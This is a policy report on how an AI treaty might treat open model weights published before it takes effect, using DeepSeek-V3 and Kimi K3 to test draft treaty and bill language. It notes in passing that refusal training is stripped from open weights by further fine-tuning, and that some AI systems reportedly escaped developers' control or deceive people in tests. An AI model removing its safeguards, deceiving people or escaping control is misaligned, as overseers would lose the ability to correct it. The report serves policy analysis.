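# Model weights published before an AI treaty: exempting them, banning their distribution or limiting their further training

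## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and what a treaty must decide about them

The core of an AI language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting the weights step by step until the outputs improve. Many developers keep the finished weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights as files that anyone can download and run, and these are called open-weight models.

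No treaty limits advanced AI yet, but researchers have begun to draft examples, including one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Copies of capable models would already be stored around the world when any such treaty took effect, so its drafters would have to decide how the law treats those copies. They could write a grandfather clause, which exempts things that already existed, or were already lawful, when a new rule began. Or they could extend the new limits to old models, but they would then face the objections to retroactive rules, which change the legal consequences of acts completed before the rule took effect. A treaty that punished a company in 2028 for having published a model in 2024 would be plainly retroactive, but a ban from 2028 onward on keeping the same model available is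 harder to classify.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This omission matters less for regulation, because the weights hold the result of the training, which is the expensive part, and anyone who has them can skip that expense.

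Publication has benefits that any restriction would put at risk. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, an advantage that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against publishing the most capable models, but it credits open weights with enabling independent auditing, reproducible research and adaptation to languages that have few tools of their own.

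### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own machines and sells or gives others access to the answers. Every request passes through those machines, so the company can filter requests, patch the model or switch it off.

On 12 June 2026, a US government order barred every foreign national from using two models made by the US developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for all customers worldwide, Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Access returned around the start of July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. By then Anthropic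 had added a filter to block attempts to exploit the models, Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

No developer could carry out an order like that for weights it had already published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists what a company can do with a model it serves: watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and discontinue the model. The company has none of these powers over copies that others have downloaded. A developer that also serves its own open-weight model can still filter and patch the version on its own machines, but a user who dislikes the filter can switch to another copy.

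A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so anyone who holds the weights can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes safeguards released with the weights as useful to people who want them and trivial for anyone else to disable. Developers also build safeguards into the weights themselves by training the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of altered versions without the refusals appeared within months of OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can download such a version, so a safeguard needs to be removed only once.

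Patching fails for a related reason. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, whereas a company that serves a model can give the fix to every user at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that no method exists for rolling back all copies of a published model. A download site can delete its files, but this does not remove mirrors, which are copies kept by people other than the publisher. Some releases never had a central site. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA observes that the protocol's design makes it hard for any one party to control.

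Licences do not restore a developer's control over published weights either. A developer can forbid military use, for example, but has little means of finding out who breaks that condition. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. A treaty body would have a similar problem, because a publisher could not give inspectors a list of everyone who held its model.

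How much this matters depends partly on the size of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models still takes money and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. NTIA similarly observed that large, heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial datacentres, whose operators can be sent legal takedown requests.

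### DeepSeek-V3 as the worked example

DeepSeek-V3 is a good model for testing treaty language because it is large and well documented, and its weights have been public since the last week of December 2024. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made it, is based in Hangzhou and is an arm of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek (2024) announced the model on 26 December, and the history of its repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has a release entry for the same day. A version of the weights was already online the day before, unannounced. The programmer Simon Willison measured the files that day and reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that they totalled 687.9 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a single ordinary hard drive.

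The announcement and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) give the same main figures. The model has 671 billion parameters (here, weights) and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only some of its weights at a time because it has a design called a mixture of experts. Most of the weights belong to blocks called experts. For every token, a routing mechanism picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert handles every token. Because the selection changes from token to token, a machine that runs the model at normal speed has to keep all 671 billion weights in memory, although it does arithmetic with only about one in eighteen of them for each token.

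The standard measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows 6 FLOP for each parameter in use and each training token, about 2 to run the text through the model and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* applies it to DeepSeek's figures:

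6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Most sources round this to 3 × 10²⁴. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own numbers, but Epoch AI checked it against the hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 55 days, which implies that the run achieved some 23% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. That is unremarkable, if anything slow, so there is little reason to suspect that the company hid a larger run. The choice of parameters to count matters more to a drafter. Multiplying by all 671 billion would give a figure eighteen times higher, so a treaty with a FLOP limit would need to specify which parameters to count.

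The name "DeepSeek-V3" is also ambiguous. By mid-2025 DeepSeek had released six models with the same architecture, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). They include the original V3, the reasoning model R1 of January 2025, an updated V3 of March 2025 and a model for proving theorems. In this report, "DeepSeek-V3" means the December 2024 release unless otherwise stated.

None of these is still close to the most capable models. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026. DeepSeek-V3 is an example here of the older weights that would already be public when any treaty took effect.

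### Five acts a treaty can address

A treaty can regulate only what people do, and for published weights that includes at least five things: having a copy, offering it for download, serving it to users, training it further, and owning the hardware that runs it.

Storing a copy of the weights requires only a hard drive, not special chips or an internet connection, and the stored files give off no signal. For example, a university may hold DeepSeek-V3 on a backup that nobody has opened since 2025.

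Hosting here means offering the weights for download. Many writers also say that a company "hosts" a model when it serves one, a usage to watch for in draft texts. A download page, unlike a private copy, is useful only if people can find it, so a regulator can find it too. Hugging Face hosts DeepSeek-V3 for its maker, and another platform, GitCode, has a copy of DeepSeek's repository, with instructions for running the model locally.

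Serving a model means running it for customers, who send questions and get answers without receiving the weights. DeepSeek sells access to its model this way, but so can anyone else with a copy and enough chips. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V3* page, for example, lists the model in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. Serving is a form of inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs without changing its weights. Running the model at home for private use is also inference, but it isn't serving, so drafters who want to cover it must say so.

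The amount of hardware used to run a model varies widely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes serving the model in units of 32 chips for reading users' prompts and 320 for writing the answers. Willison reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that a developer had the March 2025 update running on a $9,499 Apple desktop within hours of its release, at more than 20 tokens a second. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, had shrunk the files from 641 to 352 gigabytes. A desktop can serve one patient user, while DeepSeek's cluster can serve a great many at once. A rule on serving models could therefore reach large businesses but not a person with a desktop, whether or not its drafters intended that.

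Post-training is any further training of an already trained model, and it can range from a light adjustment to the making of a much better model. Its most common form is fine-tuning, which usually uses a smaller and more specific set of examples. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours on post-training V3, less than 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek then made R1 by training V3 further, rewarding it for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of that work took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of what V3 itself took, though the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two because DeepSeek did not publish every setting.

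Some changes to weights are not training, so a limit that counts only training FLOP would not cover them. Examples are quantization and merging, which combines the weights of existing models into a new one. NTIA notes that neither technique needs new data. *Assembly of Experts* describes new variants that outsiders made by merging DeepSeek's published models.

The last of the five, owning the hardware, differs from the others because a rule about chips does not concern any particular model. The same machines can run DeepSeek-V3 or train its successor. Policy writers measure them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used datacentre chip. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept together only in monitored facilities.

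A treaty can set separate rules for keeping, hosting, serving and further training published weights. It could let everyone keep and use DeepSeek-V3 while forbidding anyone to train it into a new model like R1. It could close the download pages and leave existing copies alone, or permit downloads and require a licence from companies that serve the model to the public. These rules would also bind different people. A ban on possession applies to anyone who could store a copy, whereas a ban on hosting falls mostly on a modest number of platforms. If the treaty exempts DeepSeek-V3, drafters still have to say whether the exemption covers a copy that has been fine-tuned, merged with another model or merely compressed.

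### The drafter's dilemma

A rule that covers old weights may be impossible to enforce. Inspectors would have to look for files that fit on one drive, held by people nobody has listed, including people in countries that never joined the treaty. If many can break the treaty without being detected, each government also has a lasting reason to suspect the others.

A treaty that ignores old weights leaves a gap that grows until the treaty enters into force and binds the states that have joined. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones, according to Hedlin. If that lag held, an exemption for everything published before the treaty took effect would cover models roughly as capable, at least in that field, as the best closed models of half a year earlier. If negotiations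 took two years, most of the exempt models that matter would be ones nobody has trained yet.

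## What the published treaty drafts say about existing weights

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, published an example agreement with specific rules for existing models. Under this agreement (hereafter the MIRI draft), the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress toward artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

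An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Much of the wording is the same in both versions, and in both the drafters describe their numbers as best guesses.

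The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has published a much shorter proposal for a treaty that every UN member state would sign. It lists policy aims without articles or definitions, so an omission means less than it would in a full legal text.

### Further training of old models

The MIRI draft's two main limits on training are in Article IV, which bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Article II defines post-training in the usual way, then adds that all training on an AI created before the agreement entered into force also counts as post-training.

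That sentence puts any further training a company does on DeepSeek-V3 under the lower limit. Without it, the company could train V3 on trillions more tokens of general text, describe the work as a continuation of the original training, and claim the higher limit.

The rules for V3 would then depend on the size of the run:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone could train it further without telling the treaty body.
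- Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the developer would have to report the run in advance and give the treaty body's staff access to the code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the run would be illegal.

Under these limits, anyone could repeat DeepSeek's original post-training of V3 without permission, since it took roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran as efficiently as they did in the main run. The first phase of R1's training would be illegal. Epoch AI estimates that it used about six times the cap, and even half that figure would be too high.

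The draft also defines FLOP by the operations a computer actually performs, so the idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model such as V3 add nothing to the total. Scher and colleagues use V3 as an example of a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Nobody could train an equivalent from scratch under the draft, because the run would take three times the general limit. The post-training cap is about 3% of the compute originally used to train V3.

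Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they meant the 10²³ cap for models created before the agreement. But the definition of post-training also covers later models, so a developer who lawfully trained a new model after entry into force would face the same cap when fine-tuning it. A drafter who wanted the cap to apply only to old models would have to narrow the text.

The draft does not specify when a model counts as "created", which matters for a training run under way when the agreement takes effect. It also does not specify whether several runs on the same weights count toward one total, and the cap's usefulness depends heavily on that. The definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters by a search or learning method. It probably excludes quantization and averaging the weights of two DeepSeek models, but might include a merge that used automated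 search to find the best mixture.

Under Article II, parties must assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that exceeded the cap by using 2 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt V3 for customer service would start under this presumption. The If Anyone Builds It version has the same presumption, and its Article XII allows states to respond to such attempts, as a last resort, with sabotage or military attacks on AI hardware. The response must be necessary and proportionate.

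The two versions have the same caps and the same rule about old models, but different approval processes. In the book version, a developer could go ahead with a training run between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP if the treaty agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The book version also has no list of approved techniques and no separate veto for the United States and China. Medium-sized training runs on V3 would therefore be easier to get approved under the book version.

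The caps could change under either version, so a business built on fine-tuning old models would have no guarantee that its work would remain legal. In both, the head of the treaty body could change a FLOP threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. In the MIRI draft the council begins with two members, the United States and China, and either can block the change. In the book version the council has fifteen members and can approve the change by majority vote.

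PauseAI proposes requiring approval for new training runs on models above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. V3 has 671 billion. The proposal does not define "new training run", but if the term includes fine-tuning, even an hour's adjustment of V3 would need international approval. The MIRI draft would not restrict such an adjustment.

PauseAI would also forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. V3 is below both numerical limits, but a retrained version could still count as more powerful because of its expected capability, however little computation the retraining took.

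### Running and serving old models

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models that it would no longer let anyone train. In the notes to Article IV, Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models, including closed ones, had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so Scher and colleagues write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

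This argument about enforcement is strongest for private users, such as someone who runs V3 on a desktop. It is weaker for a company that serves V3 from a datacentre, because the draft would put inspectors there anyway, and they could presumably order the company to stop.

In the notes to Article VII, the drafters give a different reason for allowing large-scale serving. They see legitimate uses for existing services such as ChatGPT, and they judged in August 2025 that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement could go out of date. In discussing why governments should not wait and pause later, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to control inference as well as training if developers had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or one that could automate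 much of AI development. Their framework concentrates on preventing training, and they warn that controls on inference would be more invasive.

The drafters tolerate old models partly because of what models could do in the summer of 2025. Negotiators who copied the rule into a treaty in 2028 would also exempt models from 2026 and 2027, and they could not rely on the 2025 assessment for those.

Scher and colleagues cite two arms treaties that required more than their draft does. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed warships by name and made the naval powers scrap dozens of them. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues use these treaties to support setting a limit below the current maximum. They do not propose scrapping the models that exceed the limit, and the comparison would be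 weak if they did, because a model, unlike a battleship, can be copied and kept on a hard drive.

The draft also does not guarantee a right to run old models. The notes to Article V list running them among the permitted uses of a covered chip cluster, the draft's term for a set of linked chips above its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. But if the treaty body cannot be sure that a cluster is not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch it off. The treaty body may also restrict the speed of connections between chips, since training needs faster connections than inference. DeepSeek described serving V3 across hundreds of chips at a time, and a strict enough speed limit might make that impractical, even though no article forbids serving the model.

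Research restrictions could also affect how useful old weights become, because a better way to run a model can make it more useful without new training. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI, and according to the notes, the ban on algorithmic progress would extend to inference. The article itself is worded more broadly in the book version. It restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements would make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. A better method of compressing V3 might be restricted, because compression alters the weights. Both versions exclude methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting.

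Article XIII of the If Anyone Builds It version, which does not mention old models, allows the treaty agency to require tests of models that developers make through declared training or post-training. That power does not cover an unaltered copy of V3, so the agency would have no explicit mandate to check whether V3 was more dangerous than the drafters had assumed.

The other clause is in Article XV, on withdrawal. A state that leaves the treaty must cooperate in making itself unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems, including "systems above the Treaty thresholds". DeepSeek trained V3 with three times the permitted computation. Read literally, the clause would require a departing state to lose the ability to deploy V3, while every state that stayed could keep using it. The drafters may have had only new systems in mind. In practice, the departing state would give up or disable its large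 chip clusters, which would end large-scale serving but would not affect a copy on someone's desktop.

PauseAI proposes that an international agency approve deployments, and that a model be deployed only after tests have found no dangerous capabilities. This rule plainly covers a company launching a new model. It is less clear whether the rule covers a cloud company that has offered V3 since before the treaty, or one that starts offering it afterwards. The proposal does not define deployment or set a start date for the rule.

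### Hosting and publishing

None of the prohibitions in Articles I to IX of the MIRI draft mentions offering model weights for download. Hugging Face could keep its DeepSeek-V3 page, and anyone could set up another. The book version's fifteen articles contain no clause on hosting or publishing weights.

Article VIII forbids parties to host or publish *banned research*, a category that the treaty body would define within the broader field of restricted research. That field covers training methods, decentralised training, chip manufacture and chip design. The weights of V3 are a product of research into training methods but do not themselves explain how to train a model. DeepSeek's technical report does, so the article might apply more readily to the report than to the model. The draft has no exemption for research that was already public.

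The missing rule on publication matters even more for models that are still private. The draft separates old models from new ones by creation date, whether or not their weights have been published. Suppose a company has a closed model, trained with a hundred times the permitted computation, when the agreement enters into force. The specific limits in Articles IV to VIII would not stop the company from publishing the weights the next day. A government that objected would have to rely on the general duty in Article I not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, and Article I ties that duty to the activities described elsewhere in the agreement. After publication, the drafters' argument about feasibility would apply to these weights too.

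Free downloads would also weaken an optional measure against states outside the agreement. In the notes to Article VI, Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could bar those states from reaching AI models over the internet. This could deny them access to a closed model but would do little about V3, which they could download and run on whatever chips they had.

PauseAI's proposal has no clause on published weights either. It mentions existing models once, in a passage about new techniques for running AI. Some of these techniques could greatly change what existing models can do, so PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing such techniques, enforced by means similar to those used against illegal pornography. PauseAI suggests this for algorithms but not for weights.

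PauseAI's proposal would also make the creators of AI models liable for crimes that people commit with them, which might indirectly affect companies that publish weights. The proposal does not specify whether this liability would cover models released before the treaty. If it did, DeepSeek could be liable for crimes committed by V3 users whom it cannot identify or cut off. If it covered only later releases, DeepSeek would have no new liability for V3 but might be more reluctant to publish a successor.

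### The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September 2026, raises similar questions in US law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but it would not bind any other country. The bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

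Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention open weights. It contains no exemption or specific rule for models that are already public, so whether the bill would cover them depends on its general terms.

The pause does not seem to cover DeepSeek-V3. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it applies to the development of advanced AI systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. V3's training used about a third of that. The pause's effect on an open model above the threshold is less clear, because the sponsors' short summary does not specify whether fine-tuning an existing model counts as development.

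According to Stan, the pause would end once the new department had set its rules, and companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter. A cloud company that sold access to an old open model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations might need one. It is less clear that a website giving away the same weights would, since it may not be selling anything.

The scope of the ban on superintelligence is harder to determine, because it depends on capabilities and has no computation threshold. Sanders and Casar include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that "can easily be modified" to do so. Anyone can modify open weights, so an open model could fall under the ban because of what someone else might turn it into. "Match or exceed" is also a lower bar than the one in news coverage of the bill. Cappelletti, for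 example, describes a system that exceeds human ability.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Stan instead describes the last of these as a warning sign for regulators. The difference matters for existing models because some can already deceive people in tests, so a strict ban on that ability could cover models far from superintelligent. But Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

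The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty for companies. If a covered model were already public, a court might have to decide whether "deploy" includes leaving its download page online. A platform facing those penalties would probably remove the page rather than wait for a ruling.

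The new department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. For published weights, it could order such measures only for copies within US jurisdiction.

The sponsors' reasons for the bill concern the newest systems. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their developers' control, and the use of AI to create new viruses. The sponsors also accuse the companies of breaking earlier promises to pause. These reasons do not explain how the sponsors would treat a model that anyone could download before the bill became law.

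### The texts compared

In the table below, "no provision" means that the text has no clause on the point, not that its drafters support or oppose a rule. The entry for the bill relies on its sponsors' summary and news reports.

| Text | Running or serving old models | Hosting old weights | Further training of old models | Stated reason for treatment of old models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Allowed; large chip clusters monitored | No provision in Articles I to IX | Free up to 10²² FLOP; approval needed up to 10²³; banned above that | Preventing use is not feasible, but preventing large modifications is; models of August 2025 did not obviously seem dangerous to run |
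| Book version (If Anyone Builds It) | No general ban; large chip clusters monitored; possible limit on states that withdraw | No provision | Same caps, with an easier approval process | None in the articles |
| PauseAI proposal | Approval for deployments; no provision specific to old models | No provision | Approval for new training runs above a set model size; no provision specific to old models | None |
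| US bill (Sanders and Casar) | Ban on deploying superintelligence; no provision specific to old models | No provision | Pause on developing systems at or above 10²⁵ operations; no provision specific to old models | None |

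## Setting the cut-off: which weights count as already public

A treaty that treats old models differently from new ones has to define "old". Drafters have to choose which event counts, which could be publication or the end of training, and the date by which it must have happened. They also have to decide whether to name the exempt models or describe them. DeepSeek-V3 would qualify under almost any definition, since DeepSeek trained and published it in 2024. The choices matter more for recent models and for closed ones.

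### Trained before or published before

Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was in public use for part of July 2026 before anyone could download its weights. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) announced that the model was already available through the company's apps and paid service, and that the weights would follow by 27 July. *Upcoming release* (Hugging Face, 2026) still showed a countdown two days before that deadline. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the weights came out on the 27th. If a treaty had taken effect on 26 July, K3 would have counted as an existing model under a test based on when it was trained, but not under one based on when its weights were published.

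K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3, and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. If Moonshot AI trained it on only as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, training took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, nine times the MIRI draft's general limit. Willison noted on the day of release that the files total 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one hard drive, but Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips to run the model.

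K3's weights were published soon after the model was created, but a closed model's weights may never be published. Anthropic, for example, has served Claude Fable 5 to customers since mid-2026 without publishing its weights. Suppose the MIRI draft had entered into force this autumn and Anthropic published those weights in 2028. Because the draft goes by creation date, Fable 5 would count as an old model even though its weights became public two years after the halt began. Under a "published before" test, it would count as a new model. The test alone would not stop the release, but it would allow a rule against hosting new weights to cover Fable 5.

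The leading labs do not publish the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would train on the outputs, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). But the same brief proposes an antitrust exemption that would let labs cooperate on security if they published capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. If the United States adopted that scheme and then joined a treaty with a creation-date test, scheduled releases of pre-treaty models could keep adding to the stock of exempt weights.

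The publication test is also easier to verify. A release on a public site leaves a dated record that outsiders can check, whereas the developer may be the only one who knows when training finished. A company could therefore claim that a model it trained in 2028 was an unreleased one from 2026.

But using the publication test for every purpose would also remove the exemption from closed services such as ChatGPT, which the MIRI drafters wanted to preserve. A treaty could avoid this by using different tests for different acts. The creation date could determine who may keep running a model and which cap applies to its further training, while the publication date determines whether anyone may offer it for download.

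### Leaks, partial releases and altered copies

Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and other people put the weights online within about two weeks. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open models, where the LLaMA entry links to an account called huggyllama, not to Meta.

A leak makes no difference under a creation test, but under a publication test the drafter has to decide whether it counts as publication. If only the developer can publish a model, leaked weights stay outside the exemption even when thousands of people have them. If any public download counts, a thief or an employee could exempt a closed model by leaking it the day before the cut-off. A treaty could avoid both results by counting only leaks that happened before negotiations began. LLaMA's leaked weights would then count as public, and later leaks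 would not exempt a model.

Partial releases also raise the question of how many people must have access before weights count as public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale that runs from fully closed models, through paid access and paid fine-tuning, to downloadable weights and then weights published with their data and code. Only the last two levels let the public download the weights, so the natural cut-off is between paid fine-tuning and downloadable weights. Developers can still withdraw paid fine-tuning, even though it may feel open to customers.

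Some copies circulate privately before a release. Moonshot AI worked with "inference partners" before it published K3, and the marketplace OpenRouter offered the model from seven providers on the day the weights came out, according to Willison. Some of those providers may have had copies earlier. If the cut-off is meant to depend on public release, the treaty should therefore say "available for download by the general public" rather than "shared outside the company".

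The definition should also ignore most licence terms. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model. But a company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. A treaty that exempted only models published "without restriction" would leave K3 out, even though this restriction doesn't limit who can download it.

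Altered copies are the most common problem. Someone who compresses V3 in 2029 will produce files that did not exist at the cut-off, though the model is essentially the same. In summer 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. The third-largest source of derivatives on the site was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed versions and versions prepared for fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

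An exemption limited to the original files would therefore exclude much of what people run. An exemption for everything descended from an old model would cover too much, because R1 is descended from V3. The most workable test is probably whether anyone has trained the model further. A reformatted or compressed copy would keep the status of the original, and a retrained model would have to meet the treaty's limits on post-training. Merged models need a separate rule, for example one that exempts a merged model only if all its parents were exempt and nobody trained it after the merge.

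Somebody would still have to establish which model a given file descends from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) traced derivatives through a Hugging Face tag that records the parent model. This works well enough for research, but a treaty cannot rely on it, because an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the tag blank.

### A list or a rule

The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships to be scrapped, and a treaty on AI could name the models to be exempted. Each entry could include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so inspectors could confirm a match in minutes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so inspectors could identify exact copies of V3 by hash but not compressed ones.

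There are too many public models to list them all. Hugging Face had more than two million by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), and its fall 2026 report puts the number above three million, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. But nearly all of these are too small to concern a treaty about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models, including closed ones, had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Even if that number has since grown several times over, negotiators could still review each model individually.

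They should not choose the entries by popularity. A list of the 200 most downloaded models would cover 49.6% of downloads on Hugging Face, but it would be full of small models and might omit K3. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

A list also lets negotiators leave out a model that tests have shown to be dangerous, whereas a general rule would automatically exempt it along with every other model of the same age. But negotiators would have to argue over every entry, and each government has its own companies to protect. Combining the two seems better than using either alone, with a list for original models above a compute threshold and a rule for smaller models and unretrained copies.

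### How many copies exist

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Qwen models accounted for 942 million and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. These figures show that open models are popular, but they cannot be used to calculate how many copies exist.

In this count, a download is any request to the server that holds the model's files. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year and may never leave a lasting copy. The count also leaves out many copies. A company can download V3 once and copy it to a thousand machines without contacting Hugging Face again. Cloud services keep their own copies, and the count excludes downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. The total also doesn't fall when people delete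 their copies, which they do often.

Download counts also vary by source. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times in 2025 alone. That is more than Lambert and Brand give for the entire Llama family over more than two years. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data, which may explain some of the difference. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that demand for old models lasts, as Meta had released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024.

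Independent mirrors would be a better measure of whether a model could survive a ban, but public counts of them are hard to interpret. By the end of July 2026, an account called DD54 had a copy of K3's page on Hugging Face. A copied page may not contain the full 1.56 terabytes of weights, and a takedown order against the original could also remove a mirror on the same site. No count includes private copies. A drafter can safely assume that someone will still have V3 or K3 after the official pages close, but not that there are nearly as many copies as downloads.

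### The date, and the rush to beat it

The obvious cut-off date is the treaty's entry into force, which the MIRI draft uses. Treaties are signed earlier, sometimes years earlier. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years and signed it in 1991, but it entered into force only in 1994.

Open-weight models change much faster than that. In April 2026, the three leading ones were all about a week old, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) was comparing the best closed models mainly with K3. Later that month, a model from the electronics and car company Xiaomi took first place, according to Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). The strongest open model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, according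 to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In the table below, the entry for 2024 follows Lambert and Brand, who used a ranking based on users' votes, and the later entries rely mostly on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks.

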